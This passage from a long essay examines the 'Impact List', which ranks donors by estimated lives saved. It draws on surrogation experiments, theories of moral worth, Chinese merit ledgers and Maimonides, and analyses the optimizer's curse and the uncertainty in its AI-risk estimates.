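He never lied, and he may have saved far more people than he would have by staying with the clinic. A critic who thinks he should have ignored the list altogether has to accept that more people might have died. The loss is that facts about the people he helps now affect his decisions only if they also affect his score. His concern for rank makes this worse, even if every estimate is exact. A donor who cared only about an accurate count of lives would be glad to see a rival save more, but he has a reason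 to be sorry because his own rank could fall.

A ranking can influence even a reader who never gives anything, and so has no place on the list to protect and no reason to game it. Suppose she is sixteen and hasn't thought much about what makes a person good. She could work it out over many years, by admiring people and sometimes changing her mind about them, or she could take an answer from the list in a minute. Her grandfather nursed his wife through eleven years of dementia, which counts for nothing by the list's measure. She may still think he was a good man. But if a classmate says that some billionaire saved 4,000 people, she may find it hard to explain why her grandfather deserves to be mentioned alongside him.

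Nguyen's explanation for her difficulty is that people tend to believe what they can process easily, and numbers are familiar to everyone. Institutions also design metrics so that strangers can understand them without background, whereas the classmate would have had to know her grandfather to see what he did. Her case stretches the definition of value capture a little, because Nguyen is mainly concerned with how people decide what to do. Still, she will have to decide whom to imitate. Even if the best theory of moral worth turned out to be about impact, she would have learned to recognise goodness only where somebody had already counted it.

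### Experiments on surrogation

Accounting researchers have studied part of this process in experiments. They use the term surrogation for the tendency to treat a measure as the thing it measures. For instance, a manager whose job is to satisfy customers may come to think of a survey score as customer satisfaction itself.

*Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) reports two experiments on how pay affects this tendency. People surrogated more when their pay depended on a single measure of a strategic aim than when it depended on several. The effect continued after the incentive was gone, so it didn't come only from a wish to earn more. The researchers explain it by attribute substitution, in which people faced with a hard question answer an easier one without noticing. A donor who wonders how much good he did this year, and looks up his total, may be doing the same.

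A year later, the same researchers found that people surrogate less when they choose the strategy themselves (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013, *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*). To their surprise, deliberating about the strategy without choosing it made no detectable difference. If this carries over to donors, reading the reasoning behind a ranking might protect them less than deciding for themselves what to count.

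In *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, Akinyele (2019) recruited 80 online workers to play the general manager of a city's water treatment plant. They had to cut costs by choosing one of nine ways to treat the water. All nine met the numerical safety standard but differed in how much money they saved and how much they lowered water quality. Half the participants received a fixed payment of $5, and the other half a bonus of 20% of the plant's savings. Akinyele used the option they chose, from one to nine, as his measure of surrogation. The average was 4.56 with fixed pay and 6.98 with the bonus, about one standard deviation higher. He also told half of each group that the city council was rigid and the other half that it was flexible, which made no significant difference.

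The gap is large, but surrogation may not be the cause. The participants with a bonus earned more by choosing a cheaper treatment, so they could have understood that savings are not the same as clean water and taken the money anyway. Similarly, Nguyen's theory isn't needed to explain a donor who chases rank while knowing that a high rank is not the same as doing good.

Experiments without a reward avoid this problem and are more relevant to the sixteen-year-old. Bill Tayler, one of the researchers behind the earlier experiments, describes such work in Roland Berger's *Making your numbers*. People focused on a number once they understood that someone was collecting it, even with no incentive. Brain scans also showed more activity when people resisted surrogation than when they gave in to it, which Tayler takes to mean that resisting is harder.

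Explaining a decision seems to help. Strategic Finance's *Let Me Explain!* describes an experiment by Jeremiah Bentley in which people distorted their choices less to suit the measure when they could give written reasons for them. Bentley also found signs that people who bend their decisions towards the measure they are paid on come to believe that it tracks the real aim better than it does, perhaps because they dislike the inconsistency between their actions and their beliefs. The donor who passed over the better programme could likewise become convinced that it was worse.

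The subject of the explanation matters. He, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Performance evaluation criteria and information processing in complex decision making*, asked all participants to justify an investment recommendation in writing. Some knew they would be judged on the process they had followed, and others on how the recommendation served the organisation's objectives. The first experiment presented identical financial data either as large numbers of small units or as small numbers of large units. Participants judged on process estimated higher profits when they saw the larger numbers, while those judged on objectives showed no significant difference. In a second experiment, being judged on objectives also made people less likely to fixate on net income and more likely to notice whether the income would last.

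Donors could easily make the first of these mistakes. At 80 QALYs per life, a gift that saves 400 lives can also be described as 32,000 years of healthy life, and some donors may be prouder of the larger number.

Together these studies make it plausible that people start pursuing a measure in place of the aim behind it, sometimes without any reward for doing so. They are weaker evidence about lasting changes in what people value. The participants did short business tasks for organisations they had no reason to care about, while the donor had cared about his wife's town for years. That long attachment might prevent a score from changing what he values, or it might only slow the change.

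### Learning or capture

Supporters of a ranking can reply that most donors have no rich and carefully adjusted values for a score to replace. Many already go by applause, or by a charity's overhead ratio, the share of its budget that it spends on administration and fundraising. Suppose one charity has an overhead of 5% and saves a life for every $50,000, while another has an overhead of 25% and saves one for every $5,000. A donor who goes by overhead picks the first. If he switches to cost per life, he may think no harder than before, but each $50,000 he gives will save ten people instead of one. This is a good reply for donors like him, but it doesn't help with the man who funded the clinic, who had never cared about overhead.

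A number can also correct the neglect that rich values often involve. People feel more for a patient they have met than for a thousand they haven't, and much of what Nguyen admires in local knowledge comes with local loyalty. The donor's concern for his wife's town was subtle, personal and well suited to his life, but it left out almost everyone, and he needed an outside measure to see that.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don't Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business* defends metrics more bluntly, comparing their critics to people who blame speedometers for drunk driving. Strangers don't use speedometers to rank drivers, though, so the comparison fits rankings of people poorly. Nguyen accepts Fitbits as a source of data but objects to how they present the data as a score, which encourages people to care about the score for its own sake.

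*Is "Value Capture" a Convincing Objection to Gamification?*, a response to Nguyen, argues that he overlooks when people reflect. Someone who buys a Fitbit has already thought about her health and decided not to reopen the question every day, much as she might decide always to eat the same breakfast. The essay suggests that this is unproblematic if she adopted the metric willingly and checks now and then that her reasons still hold. This leaves little disagreement, because Nguyen's definition of value capture already excludes people who monitor a measure in this way. It is unclear how many people do check. Nguyen has heard many say that they put on a Fitbit for their health and found years later that they had forgotten about their health. The essay concedes that people may be too lazy for the most valuable kinds of reflection.

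It also raises a worry that would apply even to a perfect score. A person who truly maximised the score would become a kind of slave to it, with no time for novels or music, though donors who give away 1% of a fortune are far from that point.

Learning and capture can begin the same way, when someone adopts a standard she found on a list. If she has learned from the standard, she knows what it is for and will depart from it when it stops serving that purpose, whereas someone captured by it has no other standpoint from which to notice that it has stopped. Asking her won't show which has happened, because in application capture people describe their values exactly as before. Watching how she gives won't show it either, as long as the best gift also has the highest score.

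When a score no longer matches the good a donation does, donors who use it to help people should act differently from donors who just follow the ranking. Suppose researchers discover that a popular charity needs $20,000, not $5,000, to save a life. They could send every donor the same evidence, and tell a random half that the public ranking will change at once and the other half that it will change in a year. Donors who want to help people should move their money equally fast in both groups. If donors in the second group wait, many of them are following the ranking.

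Even then, they might only be ambitious, like the participants who took a bonus for cheaper water. To rule that out, the researchers would have to run the same test with people who see their totals in private, so they have nobody to impress. If some still gave by the old figure after understanding why it was wrong, it would be hard to explain their choice as either learning or showing off.

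## The objection that impact is not moral worth

A donor who gives in private and moves her money as soon as the evidence changes may save as many people as one who gives only to outrank his neighbour. An impact ranking would then rightly give them the same place, because it measures what their gifts did. Many philosophers think the first donor deserves more moral credit. The ranking could therefore mislead someone who took it as a guide to character, but how badly depends on what moral worth is, and philosophers disagree about that.

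### Giving for the right reason

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, so that even a child can safely buy from him. His customers get honest service, but fair prices are also good for business, so his conduct doesn't show that he cares about honesty. If he acts only from self-interest, Kant says, he acts in accordance with duty but not from duty, and his action has no moral worth.

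Kant then turns to people who help others because they enjoy it. He finds their kindness amiable but denies that it has true moral worth. He compares it to the love of honour, which deserves praise and encouragement, but not esteem, when it happens to make someone do what benefits everybody. His example of real worth is a kind man who still helps others because he ought to, even after his own grief has deadened his sympathy.

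This seems harsh on kind people, but it is close to what Olds needs for a billionaire who gives in order to climb a list. Readers could praise him and urge him to give more without esteeming him for it. Kant also thought that nobody can be certain of anyone's motives, even their own, so on his view no publisher could reliably rank people by moral worth either.

Nomy Arpaly argues in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) that moral worth doesn't depend on a sense of duty. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong, so he can't be acting from duty as he understands it. Arpaly thinks he still deserves credit, because he has come to see Jim as a person, and Jim's being a person is what makes it right to help him. Julia Markovits defends a similar view in *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2010), that an action has moral worth if the person's reasons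 for doing it are the reasons that make it right. Giving malaria nets is right because it saves children's lives. A donor who gives nets for the children's sake therefore earns credit, whether or not she thinks about duty, but a donor who gives them to overtake a rival doesn't.

Facts about impact matter more on this account than on Kant's. If a donor gives because her gift will protect children, she has a reason to care how many it protects, and to be troubled if she learns that another charity protects twenty times as many. But she can respond only to the evidence she has. If researchers later find that nets work less well than everybody thought, her score should fall without reducing her moral credit. Arpaly adds that credit comes in degrees. Someone who would go on helping even at great personal sacrifice cares more deeply than someone who helps only while it is easy. A record of gifts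 can't show what either would have done if helping had been harder.

A large, effective gift can still be some evidence of good character. Goodhart's law threatens that evidence, because once a high ranking rewards such gifts, vain people have as much reason to make them as kind people do. Bierson (2022), in *Ethics and Job Apps*, argues that manufacturing evidence in this way is dishonest even if the conclusion is true. He imagines a sick child whose mother won't believe he is ill unless he has a fever, so the child takes a pill that raises his temperature. The thermometer is accurate and his mother reaches the right conclusion, but he has manipulated her. A generous man who gives mainly to show people how generous he is does something similar. The comparison is limited because the man's gift, unlike the pill, may save many people.

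### Sacrifice and luck

In the Gospel of Mark, Jesus watches rich people put large sums into the temple treasury and a poor widow put in two small copper coins. He tells his disciples that she has given more than all the others, because they gave what they could spare and she gave everything she had to live on. Read as a theory of moral worth, the story makes credit depend on how much the giver sacrifices.

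Sacrifice is easier to estimate than motive, which may be why several of Olds's readers wanted to see the share of their wealth that donors had given. But sacrifice isn't enough by itself. A man who burns his savings deserves no credit, though he loses as much as a man who gives them to a hospital. It seems more plausible that sacrifice matters because it shows how much someone cares about the people he is helping. If so, the sacrifice has to be for their sake, and anyone ranking donors would still have to judge their motives.

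Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams raised a different difficulty in two 1976 papers, both called *Moral Luck*. Nagel begins with the common belief that people deserve credit or blame only for what they control. He imagines a driver who has neglected his brakes and kills a child who runs into the road. Another driver is just as negligent but gets home safely because no child runs in front of him. Most people blame the first driver far more, though the two differed only in luck. Nagel also finds luck in the circumstances people face, the characters they have, and the earlier causes of what they do. If credit required complete control, people might not deserve credit for anything.

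Williams's main case is a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who abandons his family to pursue his art. Whether he can later justify this to himself depends on whether he becomes a great painter, and he can't know that when he leaves.

Expected values remove some of this luck from the Impact List, because a donor who funds a long shot gets the same credit whether or not it succeeds. But expected values don't correct for luck in people's circumstances. A nurse may be as generous as MacKenzie Scott and still rank below her because the nurse never had 4% of Amazon to give away.

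It doesn't follow that results are irrelevant to moral worth. Nagel thought the problem had, in a sense, no solution, because people can't give up either the belief about control or the judgements that conflict with it. Someone who blames the unlucky driver more than the lucky one can hardly object on principle to giving a lucky donor more credit. Anyone who objects to a ranking of donors because of luck must also revise many ordinary judgements.

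### Three donors

The accounts lead to different rankings even in a simple case. Donor A has a fortune of $100 billion, and donor B has $5 million. Donor C has no fortune and earns $30,000 a year.

| Donor | Gift | Share of means | Cost per life | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 million | 0.1% of wealth | $100,000 | 1,000 |
| B | $1 million | 20% of wealth | $5,000 | 200 |
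| C | $3,000 | 10% of income | $5,000 | 0.6 |

The donors rank A, B, C by lives saved and B, C, A by the share of their means they gave. The second ranking is rough, because C's percentage is of a year's income and the others' are of everything they own. After giving, B still has $4 million, while C has $27,000 to live on until the end of the year. A ranking by hardship might well be C, B, A, the reverse of the ranking by lives saved.

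The table has no column for motive. Perhaps A lost a daughter to malaria and gave so that other children would live, while B gave to get invited to a dinner. If A and B exchanged motives, every number in the table would stay the same, but on Markovits's account B would deserve the credit instead of A.

A's $100 million could have saved 20,000 people at the price per life that B and C paid, so the donor in first place is also the one who missed the chance to save another 19,000. Whether that counts against him depends on what he knew and how hard he looked for better options. The 1,000 lives he did save are no less important because of it. If only one of the three gifts could go ahead, it should be A's, regardless of which donor is the best person.

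### What a consequentialist can say

Consequentialists judge actions by their results, but they don't have to rank A first as a person. Henry Sidgwick explained why in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He argued that, for a utilitarian, a quality deserves praise if praising it will do good, and that praising a quality can be more or less useful than the quality itself.

Praise for A might teach other billionaires that giving a thousandth of a fortune is enough. Praise for C might reach a million people with ordinary incomes. If each gave $3,000, at a cost of $5,000 per life saved, they would save 600,000 people. A consequentialist could therefore believe that A's gift did the most good, that B is the best person, and that the newspapers should write about C.

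One would prefer B because character includes what someone would do in other situations. A's total is larger mainly because he had more to give. If B had had A's fortune and kept his own habits, he would have given $20 billion. At $5,000 per life, that would save four million people, if charities could use that much money at that price.

Sidgwick's separation can undermine praise, which people value partly because they take it as an honest opinion. If C learned that the newspapers had praised her because doing so would be useful, she might think less of the praise, and so might the million readers it was supposed to inspire.

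The philosopher Richard Chappell thinks that ordinary praise is a poor guide to virtue. He sees real virtue as mainly benevolence that leaves nobody out and gives more weight to helping a thousand people than to helping one. But people tend to reward behaviour that marks someone as a loyal ally, and they are often hostile to altruists who take up unusual causes such as the welfare of shrimp. He also thinks that many people would rather express good values than achieve good results. For example, they would find rescuing one identifiable person by hand much more satisfying than using a fire hydrant.

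If Chappell is right, readers who dislike a list ordered by lives saved should ask whether they object to the donors or just find numbers cold. That is a fair challenge, but it doesn't support the order of the list. A man whose benevolence responded to scale would have asked how many people $100 million could save, and why he was keeping the other $99.9 billion. By that standard, A may be the least impressive of the three. Saving lives at a low cost each and giving a large share of one's means would be better signs of the virtue Chappell describes than a high total of lives saved, though even those could be due to good advice or vanity.

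Chappell also accuses people who reject consequentialism of self-indulgence, saying they put moral abstractions ahead of lives. The accusation would fit someone who wanted to stop A's gift because A was vain, but not someone who is glad of the gift without admiring A, unless A would stop giving without the admiration.

### Bad people near the top

Many people who commented on the Impact List reached the objection without any theory. One was troubled to find bad people ranked so high. Another said that the top three had all done far more harm than good. A third feared that billionaires would learn to expect admiration for giving away "relative pennies", and a fourth sarcastically blessed a donor who had given $316 to help animals out of a fortune of $5 billion.

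Olds was surprised that three commenters independently thought Elon Musk's rank, 26th of 73, would make people dismiss the whole list. He wasn't sure that also counting harms would help, since it might only give readers more assumptions to reject.

Even if a ranking counted every harm, its totals would let good and bad cancel out. A surgeon who saves 1,000 patients and murders ten people has a net total of 990 lives saved. Hardly anyone would call him a good man, or think he could make up for the murders by saving more patients. Someone who believes that a billionaire has done serious wrong may likewise think that his gifts, however large, don't make up for it.

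A different list includes a disclaimer, meant to avoid this problem, that its focus is "ultimate impact, not individual moral value". The list was compiled with help from Google's language model Gemini and names 30 provisional candidates for the people who have made the biggest positive difference to the world. Oskar Schindler doesn't qualify, because he "only" saved about a thousand people. Donor A saved the same number and gave up a thousandth of what he had, while Schindler spent his fortune and risked his life to protect the Jewish workers in his factories.

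Fritz Haber qualifies for the list because he co-invented the process behind the fertiliser that, according to the list, feeds four billion people. He also organised Germany's first large poison gas attack, at Ypres in 1915. The list also includes Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. He would probably be unknown if a colleague had been on duty that night, so his place depends heavily on what Nagel calls luck in circumstances.

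The disclaimer is clear and correctly describes how the compiler chose the names. But the captions beside the names include "The Conscience" for William Wilberforce and "The Savior" for Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer who refused to fire a nuclear torpedo. If the compiler found it hard to describe impact without moral titles, readers will probably also struggle to distinguish impact from moral worth.

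### The ledgers of merit and demerit

Moral scores are much older than websites. *The Ledgers of Merit and Demerit* (Brokaw, 1991) is a history of Chinese books that assigned points to good and bad deeds. Users added up their merits, subtracted their faults and hoped that heaven would reward a high total. In the twelfth century, Taoists and Buddhists used the ledgers as guides to salvation. The ledgers became widely popular in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, when educated men turned to them for help in the civil service examinations, the main route to wealth and office.

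Users believed that heaven kept their real score more reliably than they could. Bartlett, in a review also titled *The Ledgers of Merit and Demerit*, quotes an early text in which three Worm Spirits inside each person's body report his crimes to heaven once in every sixty-day cycle, and the Kitchen God reports separately at the end of each month.

The official Yuan Huang became the best-known user of such a record of deeds. In *Liao-Fan's Four Lessons*, Yuan tells his son that a fortune-teller correctly predicted Yuan's examination results and also told him he would die at fifty-three without a son. Yuan stopped wishing for anything. Then a Zen master persuaded him that good deeds could change his fate, and taught him to keep a daily record in which bad deeds cancelled good ones.

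Yuan vowed to do 3,000 good deeds and asked to pass the imperial examination. He passed the following year, although he took more than ten years to finish the deeds. He promised another 3,000 for a son, and his son was born. His wife couldn't write, so she used a goose feather to mark each of her good deeds with a red circle on the calendar. Some days she made more than ten circles, for giving food to the poor or buying animals at the market and setting them free.

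Yuan's third wish was to pass the highest level of the examinations, and he promised 10,000 good deeds in return. He passed after three years and became the head of a prefecture. His wife worried that there were too few chances to do good there. That night a heavenly being told him in a dream that he had already fulfilled his vow by cutting the tax on rice fields. A Zen master later explained that one sincere deed could be worth 10,000, and that the tax cut had helped more than 10,000 people. Yuan reports that he was still alive at sixty-nine.

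Freeing an animal had counted as one deed, but in the dream a single decision counted as 10,000, partly because of how many people it helped. Like donor A, Yuan could do so much good because of his position, and the tax cut may have involved very little sacrifice on his part. But the master also required sincerity, which no modern list of donors is meant to measure.

Yuan saw the danger in counting good deeds, and warns that people who keep theirs in mind and look for a reward earn only "half goodness", even if they give 200,000 pieces of gold. In one of his stories, a poor woman gives a temple two coins, all she has, and the abbot himself leads the prayers for her. Years later she returns as an emperor's concubine with thousands of pieces of silver, but the abbot sends a disciple to lead the prayers, explaining that her first gift was more sincere. The story resembles that of the widow in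 Mark, except that the abbot compares two gifts by the same woman and judges them by her sincerity rather than her sacrifice.

This advice is difficult to follow while keeping a ledger. Yuan kept his on his desk and reported his deeds to heaven every evening, along with three requests. If thinking about the total halves its value, the people who use the ledger most carefully are the most likely to lose merit by doing so.

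Liu Zongzhou (Liu Tsung-chou in older books), a Confucian philosopher of the next generation, objected to the whole system. According to Pan (2004), in *Liu Tsung-chou (1578-1645) and His Reconstruction of Ming Neo-Confucianism*, he thought Yuan accumulated merit for utilitarian reasons and that this harmed the Confucian Way. "Utilitarian" here means seeking personal advantage, not the greatest happiness for everyone. Yuan had turned virtue into a bargain with heaven, in which a number of deeds earned a degree or a son.

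Liu answered with the *Renpu*, a manual for self-improvement. Zhang (張) reports in *「即心即易，心易圓融」* that Liu spent eleven years on it and wrote three versions, the last in 1645, when he was starving himself to death after the fall of the Ming dynasty. Liu explains in his preface that the book deals with faults and not merits, to keep readers from thinking of profit. A person who followed it would look for his faults, sit in meditation and correct them. He would have no total to be proud of and no record of good deeds to set against the bad ones.

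A record of faults also has problems. A person can keep it short by failing to notice what he does wrong. It may also give too little weight to the good he could have done. Donor A could examine his conduct every night for lies and bad temper without ever asking about the 19,000 people. Liu's followers could also end up with a very long list of faults. Pan describes an association for moral improvement for which Liu wrote rules containing fifty prohibitions. Members could be penalized for watching boat races or using nicknames, and one penalty was supplying soup and cakes at a later meeting. The association could expel a man who let his wife and daughters learn music or chess.

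Liu did not stop the use of ledgers either. Yuan's ideas were popular even among scholars in Liu's own association, which split, and Liu eventually decided not to argue with them. Daoinfo's *Ledger of Merits and Demerits* dates the ledgers' popularity from the seventeenth century to the middle of the eighteenth. Brokaw finds that by the end of the seventeenth century people had come to use them less to rise in society than to keep others in their places, by prescribing the conduct proper to each rank. Whoever assigned the points could decide what goodness required, and the publisher of an influential list of donors would have some of the same power.

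### Giving in secret

Some traditions give the most credit to gifts that a public list is least likely to include. The twelfth-century philosopher Moses Maimonides arranges charity in eight levels in the *Mishneh Torah*, his code of Jewish law. At the lowest level, people give grudgingly. Near the top, neither giver nor recipient knows who the other is. Below that come gifts where only the giver knows, then gifts where only the recipient knows, and then gifts that people hand over in person before the poor ask.

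Maimonides ranks giving somebody a loan, a partnership or a job, so that he no longer needs charity, above even a completely secret gift. Both results and the dignity of the poor therefore matter in his ranking. He mentions sages who threw coins over their shoulders so that poor people could pick them up without embarrassment.

A donor on the Impact List might rank higher on Maimonides' levels of charity than one would expect. The second-highest level requires that giver and recipient not know each other's identity. A donor who pays for malaria nets through a charity doesn't know the families who sleep under them, and they have probably never heard of him, so he meets this condition even if his name is on a website. He would rank lower if he funded a clinic with his name over the door, because the patients would know who paid for it.

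Other traditions are more concerned with the giver's vanity. In the Gospel of Matthew, Jesus says that people who give to be seen have already had their reward, and that God will reward those who give in secret. The Quran approves of open charity but says it is better to give to the poor in secret. Yuan similarly writes that people who do good openly enjoy fame, while heaven rewards hidden goodness. *The Thai-Shang Kan Ying Phien*, the tract in which the Kitchen God makes his reports, tells the good man to accumulate deeds of merit and never boast of his superiority.

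These writers could combine secrecy with a score because they believed in a judge who sees everything, whereas readers of a website see only what somebody can document. Olds invites people to nominate themselves, but only if they can prove their donations to a sceptical reader. Chuck Feeney, who made a fortune from duty-free shops, hid most of his giving from the early 1980s until 1997. Even an accurate researcher using public records would have ranked him far too low then.

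A publisher could check a secret gift privately and list it under "Anonymous". The list would then count the good the gift did, but nobody could admire or envy the donor by name, so the gift would add little to the competition that Olds hopes for. The list can't reward a particular person for giving in secret, because naming the donor would end the secrecy.

Secrecy can also do harm. Chappell complains that people who keep quiet about their donations worry more about seeming to brag than about failing to encourage others to give. Yuan makes a similar point with a story about Confucius. The state of Lu rewarded anyone who ransomed a fellow citizen from slavery abroad. When a rich student of Confucius ransomed some captives and refused the money, Confucius scolded him. He said that poorer people would now be afraid of looking greedy if they accepted the reward, so fewer captives would come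 home. Feeney eventually reached a similar conclusion about his own modesty and let a biographer tell his story, hoping that other rich people would give their money away while alive.

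## Whether the people at the top did the most good

The people at the top of the list may not have done the most good. Even when nobody is trying to climb the list, people whose good was overestimated tend to end up near the top, an effect called regressional Goodhart. How much this matters depends mainly on how large the errors in the estimates are compared with the real differences between donors.

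### How a gift becomes a number of lives

In an appendix to *Introducing Impact List*, Olds describes the list's two formulas. The formula for ordinary charities uses the year the benefit begins, the number of years it lasts and the cost per QALY. For gifts meant to prevent catastrophes, Olds starts from the cost of changing the probability of an event by one in a million. He multiplies the change in probability by the number of people the event would affect, the welfare each would gain or lose in a year, and the number of years. In both cases he divides the QALYs by 80 to get lives.

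GiveWell estimates that saving a life costs about $4,000 through vitamin A supplements and $5,000 through payments to families who have their infants vaccinated. At $5,000 per life, a donor who gives $10 million to a health programme would save 2,000 people.

A second donor gives $10 million to reduce the risk that artificial intelligence will wipe out humanity. A commenter on the launch quoted the site's cost as $1.2 million per one-in-a-million reduction. With eight billion people, 100 years and one QALY per person per year, the calculation is:

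$10 million ÷ $1.2 million = 8.33 millionths
8.33 millionths × 8 billion × 100 × 1 = 6.67 million QALYs
6.67 million ÷ 80 = about 83,000 lives

That comes to $120 per life. According to another comment, the site's own result in July 2026 was $137 per life, or about 73,000 lives for $10 million. A slightly later start or a slightly smaller gain per person would explain the difference. With either figure, the second donor gets credit for around 40 times as many lives as the first.

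The evidence for the two figures is very different. GiveWell can count the children who receive vitamin A, at about $1 each, and use trials to estimate how many of them would otherwise have died. The other figure depends on millionths of a probability, which nobody can measure.

Now add a third donor, who gave $200 million to the health programme and saved 40,000 people. Whether he ranks above or below the second donor depends on one contested number:

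| Cost of a one-in-a-million reduction | Lives from $10 million for AI safety | Place relative to the third donor |
|---|---|---|
| $1.2 million | 83,000 | Above |
| $2.5 million | 40,000 | Tied |
| $12 million | 8,300 | Below |

The middle value, $2.5 million, is a median from published papers. The commenter who quoted the $1.2 million thought the two figures agreed pretty well. They do for estimates of this kind, but the difference is enough to eliminate the second donor's lead.

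The time horizon can matter far more. The default settings count only the next 100 years. Olds also offers a longtermist setting, for people who give great weight to the distant future. It covers 10 billion years, with the population slowly growing to 8.3 quadrillion. If preventing extinction counts as a gain for that whole period, without any discount, the same gift does roughly 90 trillion times as much good as under the default settings. Ten dollars would save about eight trillion lives, roughly a thousand times the number of people now alive. The list would then rank people almost entirely by what they had given to prevent extinction.

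Olds has suggested blending the assumptions of several trusted researchers or organisations. If he averaged their totals, the longtermist setting would still decide the order even at a weight of 1%, because 1% of 90 trillion is 900 billion.

Even people who care equally about all future generations disagree about such figures. In *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden accept this ethical view but question two assumptions about population. One is that humanity would eventually return to the same numbers after any catastrophe short of extinction. The other is that saving lives is the cheapest way to raise the population in the long run, though permanently expanding the supply of natural resources might do more. If either assumption is wrong, some gifts unrelated to extinction could also affect how many people live in the distant future, and a list that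 ignored this would rank donors in the wrong order.

The conversion into lives doesn't treat the causes equally either. If preventing a child's death is worth 37 years of healthy life, as GiveWell is said to assume, the first donor's 2,000 children become 925 "lives" of 80 QALYs each. The second donor's figure stays the same because Olds calculates it from person-years, so the second donor's lead grows from about 40 times to about 90.

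Somebody must also decide which cause a charity belongs to. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters plans how to feed people after a catastrophe such as a nuclear war, and Olds first put it under disaster relief. A commenter thought it was closer to AI risk, and cited an outside estimate of about $170 per life for similar policy work. Olds then had two language models prepare a separate analysis. Each change would move the organisation's donors on the list without changing what their donations had achieved.

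The site gives a negative cost per life to gifts that make AI more capable, so a gift's category can even determine whether it raises or lowers the donor's total. If someone funds a laboratory that works on both safety and capabilities, their total could rise or fall by thousands of lives depending on how a researcher divides the grant between the two.

### Why the leader is probably overrated

Suppose that donors' true impact varies by one order of magnitude, in the sense that about two-thirds of them fall between a tenth of the median and ten times the median. Suppose also that the researchers' errors vary just as much and are unrelated to the truth. On a logarithmic scale, where each step of one means ten times as much, true impact and error both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one, and

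M = G + error

where M is the measured score and G is the true impact. Someone with an estimate of 1,000 times the median has an M of 3.

How much of that 3 is real? G and the error have the same spread and the same shape, so on average each accounts for half of it. G is therefore about 1.5, which corresponds to 32 times the median. Learning M also halves the variance of G, leaving a standard deviation of about 0.71. Turning logarithms back into lives stretches the upper half of this range much more than the lower half, which raises the mean well above the median:

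median true impact = 10^1.5 ≈ 32 times the typical donor's
mean true impact = 10^1.5 × e^((ln 10)² × 0.5 ÷ 2) ≈ 119 times

The Impact List reports expected values, so it is fairer to compare its estimate with the mean, but the estimate is still more than eight times too high. There is less than a 2% chance that this donor really did 1,000 times as much good as the median. About one donor in sixty would get a score as high as his, so a list of 73 should contain roughly one.

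Statisticians call this regression to the mean. When people pick out extreme measurements that are partly due to luck, a second, independent measurement is unlikely to be as lucky. Smith and Winkler (2006) applied the idea to decisions in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimate and takes that estimate at face value should expect to be disappointed, because picking the highest introduces a bias even if each estimate is unbiased on its own.

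The overestimate grows with the number of candidates. If all the options are equally good, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error when there are 3 options and about 2 when there are 30, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. For 73 options it would be about 2.4. So if 73 donors had all done the same amount of good, and the errors were as large as above, the leader's estimate would typically be about 250 times too high. The list would look normal, with a few donors far ahead of the rest, but its order would come entirely from the errors.

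On the real list, the estimates for different donors share many errors, because each of the 28 causes has one default cost per life. If the figure for AI risk is ten times too favourable, everyone who gave to that cause rises together. The list is probably quite reliable among people who gave to the same cause, since it mostly orders them by how much they gave. It is less reliable when it compares people who gave to different causes.

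The size of the errors is hard to know, but a factor of ten is realistic even for programmes that researchers have studied carefully. GiveWell multiplies the measured benefit of deworming children by 0.13, because most of it depends on follow-ups to a single experiment. titotal's *The best cause will disappoint you* cites this adjustment in explaining how the curse affects charity rankings, and simulates a charity evaluator comparing 30 programmes. The programmes' true effects have a standard deviation of 100 lives per million dollars, and the errors in the evaluator's estimates have a standard deviation of 50. Over ten thousand runs, the evaluator typically overestimated the programme it ranked first by about 50 lives per million dollars, or 25%. That programme was the best in slightly more than half of the runs, and was usually in the true top three in the rest.

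Those errors are mild and equally large for every programme. titotal then made half of the programmes speculative. These were as good on average as the others, but the errors in their estimates were four times as large. The programme with the highest estimate was now speculative 93% of the time, and usually the wrong choice. An evaluator who ignored the speculative programmes and funded the one with the highest estimate among the rest would have saved nearly twice as many lives.

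The same can happen to donors. Suppose one donor gave to health programmes and has an estimated impact of 300 times the median, with a typical error of a factor of two. Another gave to prevent a catastrophe and has an estimated impact of 1,000 times the median, with a typical error of a factor of ten. If we knew nothing else about them, the mean true impact would be about 230 times the median for the first donor and 119 times for the second, but the second would still rank higher on a list ordered by raw estimates.

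In a 2012 paper, the management researchers Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu found a similar pattern in competitions, where the top performers may be less able than those just below them if extreme success mostly reflects luck. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* worried that this applies to comparisons between AI safety research and cash transfers to poor people, because the value of the research is much more uncertain. On the Impact List's default settings, AI safety is also the cheapest way to save a life.

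As titotal points out, though, how far to mark a cause down depends on the size of the errors relative to the real differences, so uncertainty alone is no reason to do it. If the true impact of gifts to prevent catastrophes varies by two orders of magnitude, and the errors are still one order of magnitude, then four-fifths of a high score is real on the logarithmic scale. The median true impact of someone who scores 1,000 would then be about 250 instead of 32. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some numbers from their own simulation but confirmed that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart.

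In the discussion under *The best cause will disappoint you*, one reader defended rankings of causes by arguing that expected impact varies so much between causes that the optimiser's curse is a minor problem. But we can see only how much the estimates vary, and large errors would also make them vary. A thousandfold gap between two estimates could result from a thousandfold difference in impact or from one bad guess about the probability of extinction.

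The same discussion quotes a 2011 warning from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell. He thought that people who calculate expected values from rough guesses should adjust the result heavily towards what they would have believed without the calculation, and that most adjustments that look conservative are much too small. Another commenter wondered how often people privately believe that their cause can't be as good as they estimated but is probably still very good. If many do, the published estimates are higher than the people publishing them believe.

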